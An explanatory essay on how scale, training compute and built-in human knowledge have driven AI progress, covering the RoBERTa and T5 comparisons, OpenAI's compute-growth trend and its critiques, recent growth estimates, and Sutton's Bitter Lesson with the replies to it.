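In July 2019, Liu, Ott and colleagues at Facebook and the University of Washington showed in *RoBERTa* that comparing models by size can be misleading. They kept the BERT-Large architecture but changed how they trained it. They used larger batches and longer passages, varied which words they hid, and dropped a secondary task in which BERT judged whether two passages belonged together. Then they added more text and trained for longer.

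| Model | Text | Passages processed, relative to BERT | MNLI accuracy | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 16 GB | 1 | 86.6% | 81.8 |
| RoBERTa, similar text | 16 GB | about 3 times | 89.0% | 87.3 |
| RoBERTa, more text | 160 GB | about 3 times | 89.3% | 87.7 |
| RoBERTa, longest training | 160 GB | about 16 times | 90.2% | 89.4 |

BERT-Large had roughly three times as many parameters as BERT-Base and scored 2.2 points higher on MNLI. Better and longer training added 3.6 points with almost no change in size. Even the longest run showed no overfitting, and Liu and colleagues expected further training to help.

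RoBERTa is evidence against measuring progress by parameter count alone, but it isn't much evidence against scale in general, because its final version processed about 16 times as many passages as BERT, drawn from ten times as much text. The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of more training from that of better training, because the largest single improvement, in the first RoBERTa row of the table, came from changes that included both.

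### Fewer parameters, similar results

ALBERT, which Lan and colleagues released in September 2019, reuses the same parameters in every layer. Its best version had fewer parameters than BERT-Large but scored higher. In Shoeybi and colleagues' comparison, it scored 90.8% on MNLI, and a Megatron version of BERT with 1.3 billion parameters scored about 91%.

However, reusing a parameter saves memory but not computation. Raffel and colleagues point out that, apart from the parameter sharing, ALBERT's best version was similar in size and architecture to the 3-billion-parameter T5. ALBERT's GLUE record also came from averaging between 6 and 17 models per task, which probably made its predictions take more compute than those of the 11-billion-parameter T5. ALBERT's parameter count is therefore a misleading guide to its compute, and its record is poor evidence that good results need little compute.

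DistilBERT (Sanh et al., 2019) kept most of BERT's performance with fewer parameters. It was trained by *distillation*, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one. Because the large network has to be trained first, DistilBERT shows that a smaller network can hold much of what BERT learned, but not that it could have learned as much from raw text.

Models with the same number of parameters can also require different amounts of computation, depending on their design. T5 has two stacks of layers, one for the input and one for the output, while BERT and GPT-2 have one. According to Raffel and colleagues, the second stack doubles the parameters but keeps the amount of computation similar. T5 has about seven times as many parameters as GPT-2 but uses less than seven times as much computation per token.

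### Why scores from different papers are weak evidence

Shoeybi and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 3.9-billion-parameter version of BERT that scored 91.4% on MNLI, 4.8 points above BERT-Large's 86.6%. They also trained a model about the size of BERT-Large, and it scored 89.7%. Different training therefore accounts for about 3.1 points of the gain, and an almost twelvefold increase in parameters for the other 1.7.

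The GPT-2 and Megatron-LM papers allow a similar check, because each includes a model of about 350 million parameters. Nvidia's Megatron-LM model did much better than OpenAI's GPT-2 on WikiText-103, with a perplexity of 19.31 against 26.37, but much worse on LAMBADA, with an accuracy of 45.2% against 55.5%. Nvidia trained on Wikipedia (without the test articles) and OpenAI removed it from its training data, which probably explains most of the WikiText-103 difference. The LAMBADA difference may come partly from scoring, because OpenAI filtered out very common words as answers, which raised its largest model's accuracy from 52.7% to 63.2%. On each test, the difference between the two models is as large as the effect of doubling or tripling a model's size.

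Leaderboards further distort comparisons between models. BERT's GLUE score came from a single model, while RoBERTa's came from averaging five to seven models per task. Many teams also adopted a formulation of one GLUE task that, according to Liu and colleagues, made it significantly simpler. New systems attract attention mainly when they beat the record, so the scores in a list of records will rise whether the improvements come from size, data, tuning or luck.

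The comparisons within each paper avoid most of these problems, and in all four, larger models usually did better. But Baidu increased the data along with the network, while these teams mostly held the training text fixed. None of the four papers fitted a formula to its results or used small models to predict how a larger one would do, so they showed that size had helped so far but not how much another tenfold increase would help.

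### Did the results of 2019 show diminishing returns?

Some people thought the gains were running out. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay published after GPT-3, the independent writer Gwern recalls that he had suspected from Megatron-LM, T5 and several other models that the scaling curves "had started to bend". He had thought that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further.

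The T5 results show why that was a reasonable view. The model in each row of this table has roughly three and a half to four times as many parameters as the one above it. The last three columns are calculated from the SuperGLUE scores.

| Parameters | SuperGLUE | Points gained | Distance from 100 shrinks by | Distance from the human score shrinks by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 63.3 | | | |
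| 220 million | 76.2 | 12.9 | 35% | 49% |
| 770 million | 82.3 | 6.1 | 26% | 45% |
| 2.8 billion | 86.4 | 4.1 | 23% | 55% |
| 11 billion | 88.9 | 2.5 | 18% | 74% |

Each increase in size raised the score by fewer points than the one before. That alone proves little, because a perfect power law has the same property. The fourth column is stronger evidence of diminishing returns, since the percentage fell by half, and under a power law with no floor it would stay constant. But nobody knew the highest achievable score. If it was close to the human score, as the last column assumes, the returns weren't diminishing at all. T5 beat people on some of the tests, so the human score isn't a true ceiling either. Once models were within a few points of the top, SuperGLUE was a poor way to measure whether returns were diminishing.

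Making T5 larger barely improved its English-to-Romanian translation. It scored 28.0 with 220 million parameters and 28.1 with 11 billion, far below the record of 38.5. The most likely reason for the gap is that T5 was pretrained only on English, while the best translation systems used more suitable data and methods.

Lan and colleagues found that enlarging BERT beyond BERT-Large lowered its scores. Shoeybi and colleagues later traced this to the order of operations inside each layer, in particular where the network rescales its internal values. After they rearranged these operations, results improved steadily as the model grew from 336 million parameters to 1.3 billion and then 3.9 billion. They reported the fix in a version of their paper that cites work from 2020, so someone following the field in late 2019 could easily have seen the apparent limit but not the correction.

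The teams that built the largest models were more optimistic than Gwern. Raffel and colleagues expected cheaper and faster hardware to keep making larger models worthwhile, and Shoeybi and colleagues called further scaling a promising line of research. Neither group made a forecast that a larger model could test. Gwern did name a size at which he expected trouble, and he conceded that GPT-3, at 175 billion parameters, had passed it without the bend he expected.

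## How fast was training compute growing, and could the growth last?

Larger models take more computation to train, which costs more money. In May 2018, a month before GPT-1, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012 and was doubling every 3.4 months.

People used this result to argue that training compute had grown very fast, that this growth had caused much of AI's progress, and that it would continue. The OpenAI post is good evidence for the first claim but much weaker evidence for the other two.

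### Two ways to estimate a training run

The post's main chart, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, covers 15 systems. AlexNet, an image classifier, won the ImageNet competition in 2012 and persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Amodei and Hernandez picked well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and were published with enough detail to estimate it.

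Where possible, they counted operations. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps to classify one image, and each step counts as two operations. Training roughly triples the total, because the computer must also work backward through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter. AlexNet made 90 passes through 1.2 million images:

1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion steps × 2 × 3 = about 0.0054 petaflop/s-days

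When a paper didn't describe the network in enough detail, they started from the hardware instead. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two GPUs, each with a top speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so Amodei and Hernandez assumed that a GPU does useful arithmetic at a third of its top speed:

2 GPUs × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 = about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

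They used both methods on several systems, and the results agreed fairly well.

| System | Counting operations | Hardware time |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural architecture search (designing networks) | 22 | 31 |

OpenAI aimed to estimate training compute to within a factor of two or three, but at least one point on the chart is less certain than that. For Google's translation system, OpenAI multiplied its estimate by about 32 to account for a production version that used far more data. It knew only that the true multiple was probably between 10 and 100.

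### From 300,000-fold to 3.4 months

Training compute rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, 61 months later. That is about 18.2 doublings, or one every 3.35 months. Amodei and Hernandez got 3.4 months by fitting a line through all the data points. If the compute estimate for either system were off by a factor of three, that would add or remove about 1.6 doublings, and the doubling time would change only to 3.1 or 3.7 months.

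OpenAI's post originally gave slightly different numbers. *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) quotes a doubling time of 3.5 months and a comparison with Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. AI Impacts, a research group on AI timelines, published that page the day after the post. OpenAI first gave Moore's law a doubling time of 18 months, which implied a 12-fold rise over the same period, and later changed these figures to two years and 7-fold. The change from 3.5 to 3.4 months matters very little, since it alters the total growth over 61 months by a factor of 1.4.

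Faster chips explain only a small part of the rise in training compute. From 2012 to 2014, most of the large runs used between one and eight GPUs, each rated at 1 to 2 trillion operations a second. From 2014 to 2016, they used 10 to 100 GPUs, each about five times as fast. After that, bigger batches and new training methods let researchers use many more chips at once. Amodei and Hernandez thought the main causes were this parallelism and a growing willingness to pay for it.

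In November 2019, Girish Sastry and three colleagues at OpenAI added older results, beginning with the perceptron. Before 2012, training compute had doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law. The older estimates are rougher, and the team aimed only for the right order of magnitude. They saw little sign in the data of the booms and busts in AI funding, and suggested that the change after 2012 came from both what was technically possible and what people were willing to spend.

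### Did more compute cause the progress?

The chart plots compute against time and has no measure of performance. It couldn't easily include one, because systems that label photographs and systems that play Go have no score in common. Data and algorithms were also improving over the same years. Causation also runs partly from methods to compute, since a company is more likely to pay for a huge run when it already has a method that can use one.

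Amodei and Hernandez wrote that more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance in many areas, but cautioned that huge runs sometimes just expose the weaknesses of current algorithms. They also listed important results that had needed very little compute. The original transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days in June 2017, about 1/20,000 of the compute used for AlphaGo Zero, but had far more influence on later AI.

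Controlled experiments, such as the 2017 Baidu curves and the T5 comparisons, are better evidence that scale improves results, because they held most other things fixed.

But more recent models show that compute doesn't fully explain the differences between systems. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, reports that xAI's Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model but didn't seem markedly better than smaller rivals. Some people suspected that xAI had weaker algorithms. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a graph of OpenAI's pretraining losses, which shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason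 at length before answering. Those methods also use a lot of compute, so the graph is evidence that progress didn't come from pretraining alone, but not that compute in general was unimportant. OpenAI admits that it measured the losses on a small amount of text.

### A reason for pessimism

OpenAI said in its post that it was worth preparing for "systems far outside today's capabilities" if the trend continued. Many readers took the post as a sign that powerful AI was closer than they had thought. Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a guest post for AI Impacts, argued that the same numbers could just as easily suggest it was further away.

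People who underestimated the growth of compute overestimated how much a given increase in compute improved results. Suppose a test score rose by 10 points in five years, and people believed compute had grown tenfold in that time. They would expect another tenfold increase to add another 10 points. If compute had in fact grown 300,000-fold, or about five and a half factors of ten, each tenfold increase would have added fewer than 2 points. People who underestimated the growth also overestimated how long progress could continue, because such fast growth would soon become too expensive. Garfinkel pointed out that in other fields, such as drug development, people usually treat fast-rising research spending as a bad sign.

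This is a good argument against judging the returns to compute from the history of famous results. It doesn't affect the exponents Baidu measured, because Baidu's experiments varied the data and network size directly. For someone who already had a learning curve, OpenAI's post showed only how quickly the field was moving along it.

Garfinkel also gave the best argument for optimism. If AI needs some minimum amount of compute to match a person, and having that much is nearly sufficient, then faster growth in compute means AI will match a person sooner, regardless of how much progress past increases produced. He thought it would be very hard to support every step of this argument convincingly. Even if the argument held, he wrote, the data might only mean reaching the threshold in five years instead of ten.

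### When would the trend become unaffordable?

Two months after the OpenAI post, Ryan Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) worked out how long anyone could keep paying for the trend. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. The compute used in the largest runs was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of computation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years. He calculated that the cost of the largest run was therefore growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

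| Who pays | Most they might spend on one project | Increase over AlphaGo Zero | Trend becomes unaffordable after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technology company | $20 billion, about a year's research budget at Amazon or Google | 2,000 times | 3.5 to 4.5 years |
| The US government | $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, as in the peak year of the Manhattan Project | 20,000 times | 5 to 6 years |
| The US government, with computing 1,000 times cheaper than expected | $200 billion | 20 million times | 8 to 10 years |

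How long the trend could last doesn't depend much on the budget, because the cost grows exponentially and ten times as much money adds only a little more than a year. Carey combined the two rates slightly incorrectly. The cost should grow tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years, which shortens each of his limits by about 7 or 8%. He stressed that these were upper limits and that the trend might stop much sooner. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to continue for another five years on existing types of hardware, which Carey called a bold prediction.

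Amodei and Hernandez had also expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but they put more emphasis on how much spending could still grow. They believed the largest runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. They also pointed out that companies already owned many more chips for running AI systems than for training them. They thought it would be a mistake to rule out several more years of growth.

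Carey then asked which milestones the trend might pass before it ended. One was the compute needed to simulate a human brain from birth to age 18. The median of the published estimates he used was 10^18 operations a second, or 1,000 petaflop/s. Over 18 years, or about 6,570 days, that is roughly 7 million petaflop/s-days. The trend would reach that level in about three and a half years.

The milestone is very imprecise, because estimates for the brain ranged so widely that the total could be anywhere from 200 petaflop/s-days, which AlphaGo Zero had already passed, to 70 trillion, which was out of reach for decades. It also applies only to an AI that learns as efficiently as a brain, and nobody knew how to build one. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman, or nearly 300 years of play at an hour a game. Carey calculated that the trend would need another 14 months to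 reach enough compute to simulate a brain for that long. Simulating the evolution of the nervous system would take far more compute than the trend could reach.

### Which systems belong on the chart?

OpenAI would have found a different trend if it had drawn its chart at a different date. The doubling times below are calculated from AlexNet's 0.0058 petaflop/s-days and the date of each later system. The compute figure for AlphaGo Zero is the one Carey used, and the one for GPT-3 comes from OpenAI's paper on that model.

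| Last system | Date | Petaflop/s-days | Doubling time since AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Speech 2 | December 2015 | 0.30 | 6.9 months |
| Xception (images) | October 2016 | 5.0 | 5.0 months |
| Neural architecture search | November 2016 | 22 | 4.2 months |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1,860 | 3.3 months |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3,640 | 4.8 months |

The systems behind the fastest growth also used compute in unusual ways, quite unlike training one large network on one large dataset. The architecture search trained 12,800 separate networks to find a good design, and AlphaGo Zero generated its own training data by playing millions of games.

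Sevilla, Heim and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), using 123 systems going back to 1952. They chose systems that had, for example, gained over 1,000 citations or made an important advance. Between 2012 and 2022, compute doubled every 5.7 months, with a 95% interval of 4.9 to 6.7. That is about 4.3-fold growth a year, compared with about 11.5-fold for a doubling time of 3.4 months.

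The two studies roughly agree about the years they both cover. When Sevilla and colleagues limited their data to systems from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, in December 2017, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months. The difference between the studies' overall estimates therefore comes mostly from the years after 2017.

Sevilla and colleagues considered two explanations. Growth may have slowed after 2017. Or a few rich companies may have begun a separate series of very large projects in late 2015, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo and using about a hundred times as much compute as ordinary research. A trend line that starts with ordinary systems and ends with the very large ones will be steeper than the trend line for either group. They preferred this second explanation. In their main results, compute doubled every 5.7 months for ordinary systems and every 9.9 months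 for the very large ones.

They acknowledged a weakness in their split. They first decided by eye which systems counted as very large, then chose a statistical cutoff that reproduced that decision. Moving the cutoff changed the results only slightly, but the large group had about 20 systems, so its slower growth could be noise.

One or two systems can also change the estimate. For runs that set a record between 2016 and 2022, Sevilla and colleagues give a doubling time of 7.5 months without AlphaGo Zero and a related program, AlphaGo Master. With both included, their table gives 8.5 months and their text gives about a year.

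### The forecast meets GPT-3

GPT-3 appeared 31 months after AlphaGo Zero, long enough for about nine doublings at 3.4 months each. On that trend, it would have used roughly 550 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, or about a million petaflop/s-days. It used 3,640, only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. Errors of a factor of two or three in the estimates can't explain the nearly 300-fold gap between the trend and GPT-3's actual compute. In a 2021 analysis summarized by Sevilla and colleagues, Alex Lyzhov estimated that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and concluded that growth had stalled soon after OpenAI described it.

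The trend ended long before it reached Carey's ceilings, because nobody chose to spend billions of dollars on one model. With his starting figure of $10 million and his assumptions about falling prices, a training run that kept up with the trend in May 2020 would have cost between about $1 billion and $3.5 billion, well below the $20 billion he thought a technology company could manage. A rough outside estimate put GPT-3's training cost at $4.6 million.

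Training compute for language models grew much faster than the OpenAI trend. Wikipedia's *List of large language models* gives GPT-1's training compute as 1 petaflop/s-day. GPT-3 used 3,640 times as much 23 months later, which is a doubling about every two months. Language models had started far behind game-playing systems and were catching up. This faster growth could last only until they caught up, because any further increase would then also have to raise the overall record.

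This is probably why the stalled trend predicted later progress so poorly. The record for training compute only doubled in 31 months, while the compute used for the most promising application grew about a thousandfold. The stall didn't lead to the disappointing progress that Garfinkel's pessimistic reading would have suggested.

### Growth since 2020

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and increasing about 10,000-fold in total. The nonprofit research institute's summary of its main findings gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold a year. The largest run estimated there is Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 5.8 million petaflop/s-days. Companies now rarely reveal their training compute, so larger runs may well exist.

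The table compares actual growth since AlphaGo Zero with what different doubling times would have produced.

| Growth since AlphaGo Zero | By GPT-3 (31 months) | By Grok 4 (93 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2 years, as in Moore's law | 2.4 times | 15 times |
| Doubling every 5.7 months, the 2012–2022 average | 43 times | 80,000 times |
| Doubling every 3.4 months, OpenAI's trend | 550 times | 170 million times |
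| Actual | 2 times | 3,100 times |

Extrapolating OpenAI's trend to Grok 4 overestimates its training compute by a factor of about 55,000, while assuming a return to Moore's law underestimates it by a factor of 200. The average doubling time of 5.7 months, measured from AlphaGo Zero, understates the longer-run growth rate because AlphaGo Zero used an unusually large amount of compute for its time. From AlexNet to Grok 4, compute doubled about every 5.2 months, which matches Epoch AI's figure for language models since 2020. The whole period is therefore best summarized as growth of about fivefold a year, with a faster burst in 2016 and 2017 that Amodei and Hernandez mistook for the normal rate.

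Grok 4's training compute also came close to Carey's median estimate for simulating a human childhood, about four years later than the trend implied. Grok 4 didn't acquire the abilities of an 18-year-old, which is consistent with Carey's argument because it applies only to a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

OpenAI's hardware method can still give rough estimates for newer runs. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 GPUs for 90 to 120 days. If each chip has a peak speed of about 2.5 petaflop/s, like Nvidia's recent chips, and runs at a third of that, the total is between 7 and 10 million petaflop/s-days, a little more than for Grok 4. This estimate depends on a press report, an assumed chip and a guess about utilization, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

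Infobae puts the cost of the run at $500 million to $1 billion, a small fraction of Carey's $20 billion ceiling for a private company. That ceiling is now out of date. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic, a company that didn't exist when Carey was writing, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Carey had assumed budgets would stay roughly fixed unless AI transformed the economy, but they grew a great deal because investors and customers believed AI was worth paying for.

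Epoch AI expects current trends to continue through 2030, but it says part of the growth has come from training for longer. Training runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because a company that starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish first. Once runs stop getting longer, compute will grow more slowly unless companies add chips or improve them faster than before.

The supply of chips may matter more. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, so a training run that grows fivefold a year needs twice as large a share of new capacity each year. There was room for this in 2025, when OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI points out that once the leading companies use most of it, total chip production will limit their growth. Speeding up production would be hard, because companies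 are already spending close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure.

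## What does the bitter lesson claim, and how strong are the replies?

In March 2019, ten months after OpenAI published its estimate of how fast training compute was growing, Richard Sutton posted a short essay called *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He argued that as computation became cheaper, general methods that used a lot of it had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge, and that AI researchers kept refusing to accept this.

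### The argument

Sutton's reasoning has five steps:

1. Computation gets exponentially cheaper, so researchers will have far more of it later than they have now.
2. Knowledge that researchers build into a system helps at first, but the gains level off. It also complicates the system, which makes extra computation harder to use.
3. Search (trying out many possibilities, such as moves in a game) and learning keep improving as computation grows.
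4. Given enough time, search and learning therefore overtake systems with built-in knowledge.
5. Researchers should build general methods for discovering things, and leave out what people have already discovered.

An invented example shows why researchers might keep making the same mistake. Suppose a hand-built program has an error of 15% and can't improve. A learning program starts at 40%, and its error halves with each 32-fold increase in compute. If compute doubles every two years, each halving takes ten years. Over a three-year project, the learning program's error falls only to about 32%, so it looks like a failure. It overtakes the hand-built program after about 14 years and reaches 10% after 20. A researcher who judges by the results of each three-year project would choose the hand-built program after each of the first four, even though the learning program is better in the long run.

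The second step is the hardest to establish, and it is a claim more about researchers than about machines. Sutton concedes that the two approaches "need not run counter to each other", but thinks that in practice they do, because time spent on one is time not spent on the other and because people get attached to their own ideas.

He also has a reason for the fifth step that doesn't depend on the price of computation. He thinks the contents of minds are far too complicated for anyone to write down, so he would leave the system to find out how to think about things like space, objects and symmetries.

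### Do the four cases support it?

Chess supports the argument less well than Sutton suggests. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined roughly 200 million positions a second on custom chips. But a chess program can't usually search to the end of the game, so it has to score the positions where it stops. The physicist Michael Nielsen points out in his notes on the essay that Deep Blue's scoring used about 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. One gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by a pawn if that pawn could capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's builders considered this feature critical in the second game of the match. Other features came from expert analysis of games that earlier versions had lost.

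Deep Blue was therefore a hybrid of search and human knowledge. Nielsen guesses that a self-taught chess program would have lost badly to it in 1997. The compute figures make that very plausible. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 performed about a trillion operations a second, and at that speed AlphaGo Zero's training would have taken about 5,000 years. Chess needs less training than Go, but the difference is too small to close that gap.

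Go is the strongest of the four cases. For decades, programmers tried to reduce search by using human understanding of the game, and Sutton judges those efforts "irrelevant, or worse". AlphaGo learned partly from human games, but its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero started with only the rules and played better. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*), Sutton described AlphaGo as in some sense a scaled-up TD-Gammon with a new search method. TD-Gammon was an older program that learned backgammon by reinforcement learning.

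However, Go has two advantages that most problems lack. The program can compute the exact effect of each move, and it can play any number of games and always get a clear result. Sutton made the first point himself in a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, where he said that the field still has essentially no systems that learn a model of their world and then plan with it.

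In speech recognition, early programs with hand-written knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical programs based on hidden Markov models. These models treat speech as a chain of hidden states, each of which produces certain sounds with certain probabilities. Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's speech research, joked that his recognizer improved every time he fired a linguist (quoted in Anna Rogers, 2026, *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*). The case shows that learning beat hand-written rules, but the winning programs still relied on human work, because they learned from recordings that people had transcribed, as Deep Speech 2 later did.

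Vision creates a problem for Sutton's advice. He correctly says that neural networks displaced hand-designed features such as SIFT, a recipe for describing small patches of an image. He adds that these networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". But a convolution applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so whatever the network learns about a shape in one corner also works in the others. Researchers who use convolution are building in a simple way of thinking about space and symmetry, which Sutton tells them not to do.

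Later work gives Sutton some support. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study of 20 years of papers from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, which found that the field had strongly adhered to the lesson's principles. This is better evidence of what researchers chose to work on than of which methods worked. The article also cites a reinforcement learning study in which general techniques for stabilizing training did significantly better than improvements specific to reinforcement learning.

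Sutton picked his four successes to illustrate his point, so we can't infer from them how often the general method wins. Nielsen offers counterexamples. Nobody builds operating systems or pocket calculators with deep learning, and in factoring large numbers, human mathematical insight has brought far more progress than faster chips. Sutton could reply that these aren't AI problems. Nielsen thinks that reply is a cheat, because it reserves the term "AI" for whatever traditional programming does badly. He has a point, but Sutton was advising AI researchers, who do mostly work on problems of that kind.

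### How long is the long run?

The essay contains almost no numbers. Sutton gives no growth rate for computation, no measure of how much a method gains from it, and no timeline. He doesn't mention Baidu's learning curves or large language models, although OpenAI had announced GPT-2 a month earlier. In the Sequoia interview, he said that he was responding to decades of experience, especially with AI based on hand-written symbols and rules, and had given a talk on the subject a year before.

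Nielsen complains that a method that will "ultimately" win might take five years or a hundred. The earlier estimates from Baidu's exponents give a rough answer for two tasks. Halving the error on ImageNet would take about 34 times as much compute, and halving the loss in word prediction would take about 50 million times as much.

| Growth of compute | Time to halve ImageNet error | Time to halve word-prediction loss |
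|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years (Moore's law) | 10 years | 51 years |
| Fivefold a year (largest training runs since 2012) | 2 years | 11 years |

These figures have all the weaknesses of Baidu's fits, but they show that "the long run" could mean the length of a single grant or an entire career, depending on the task. They also show that falling prices, which Sutton calls the ultimate reason for the lesson, explain only part of the growth in computing power, since companies also bought many more chips.

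*Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020) makes a similar objection using OpenAI's scaling laws, published that January. It argues that computation alone was generally not what improved AI over the long run, because each steady improvement in loss required about ten times as much data as well as compute. The post also admits that nobody knew how loss related to abilities people care about, such as translating well. If a small drop in loss brings a large gain in ability, the objection is much weaker.

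### Brooks on the total cost

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that deep learning had moved the human work rather than removing it.

He began with convolution, which people designed because an object can appear anywhere in a picture. He thought a network would need many orders of magnitude more computation to learn this for itself. It's easy to see why. A 224 × 224 image has about 50,000 pixels, so a layer that connects every pixel to every position in an output of the same size needs about 2.5 billion weights, while a convolution with a 3 × 3 filter needs nine.

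The best answer came the following year, when Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced the vision transformer, which uses no convolutions once it has cut the image into patches. It did worse than ResNets of similar size when trained on ImageNet alone, but when pretrained on JFT it did better than the best ResNets and took less compute to train. It still processes every patch with the same weights, so some of the built-in knowledge remains. But Brooks had greatly overestimated how much compute it would take to do without the rest, at least for a company with a dataset as large as JFT.

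Brooks's next argument has held up better. People see a stop sign as red in sunlight or shade, even though the pixels a camera records change a great deal. He described a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, which no person would do, because speed limit signs are white. A company could collect and label enough pictures to teach a network about color, but he considered that "just as much building knowledge in" as programming the knowledge directly. He said the same of choosing a network design for each problem.

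The two kinds of work differ, though. Labeling a stop sign takes time, but the labeler needs no theory of color vision, and a company can hire a thousand people to do it. Training on hashtags or ordinary text requires no special labeling. The knowledge still comes from people, as Brooks said, but researchers don't have to understand it or write it down.

Brooks also objected to the amount of data and energy that neural networks used. They needed up to billions of examples where a person might need a handful. The computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20. Chip designers were responding with processors specialized for particular networks, but these took more human ingenuity to design and might not suit the next problem. Some computer architects told him that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was stretching from one year to twenty, and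 only very large companies could still pay for the biggest training runs. He didn't think AI could keep advancing this way.

So far it has, because spending rose faster than chips improved. Nielsen had expected this, and guessed that many organizations would eventually pay millions of dollars to train a network. But Brooks was right about who would be able to afford it. His comparison with people has also held up well enough for Sutton to adopt it. Oak Lab, which Sutton founded with his former student Khurram Javed, aims to run a trillion-parameter system on 20 watts. Javed admits this is impossible with current memory chips but hopes it will be feasible in five to ten years.

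### When is built-in knowledge worth having?

Shimon Whiteson, a reinforcement-learning researcher at Oxford, defended built-in knowledge in a Twitter thread. The newsletter Dynamically Typed, in *A Turing Award for deep learning*, called it one of the most interesting responses to Sutton. Whiteson pointed out that the best systems all contained human knowledge in their structure, such as the convolutions in image networks and the recurrence in LSTMs. He said researchers had tried many ideas and discarded most of them, as in any science, and that the few that survived mattered as much to the results as the computation did. He also drew the opposite conclusion from Sutton about the complexity of the world, arguing that without good assumptions to narrow it down, search and learning would face far too many possibilities. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had been making a wider case for built-in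 structure.

Both of Whiteson's examples have since lost much of their importance, because transformers don't use recurrence and mostly don't use convolution. Yet people designed the transformer too. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, its advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so human ingenuity mattered more in larger runs. Sutton wouldn't object to that, since he said in the Sequoia interview that the field does need "fancy algorithms", as long as they scale with computation. The disagreement is then about whether to use knowledge of how to learn or knowledge of the subject. An assumption like convolution contains some of each, and neither side has a rule for separating them.

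Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam and Qualcomm, came closest to offering a rule for when human knowledge is needed. In *Do we still need models or just more data and compute?* (April 2019), he argued that Sutton had left out data. A network can learn the patterns from data if it has enough, but otherwise people have to supply some of the knowledge. Go has unlimited data because a computer can generate the games, whereas a self-driving car will meet situations that never occurred in its training.

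Welling meant generative models, which describe how causes produce what we observe. For example, a disease produces symptoms, and a doctor reasons backward from the symptoms to the disease. Qualcomm (2020) set out this view in a post on its website, arguing that the world is simpler to model from cause to effect and that the answer to the dispute between built-in rules and learning probably lies between the two.

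Pretraining weakens this argument, because a model can learn from other data when a task has little of its own. Kolesnikov and colleagues' network needed only ten labeled photographs per category to do well on ImageNet, because it had already trained on JFT. The knowledge that made up for the scarce labels came from more data. Pretraining helps much less where no large, related collection exists.

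Physics and chemistry provide better evidence for built-in knowledge, though this evidence doesn't quite fit Welling's rule either. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on lattice field theory, which calculates how particles behave on a grid of points. Cranmer says some problems in the field are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once researchers build in the symmetries. On Welling's account, the benefit of built-in knowledge should shrink with more data, but it grew in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's tests on molecules. That also contradicts Sutton's claim that the benefit levels off.

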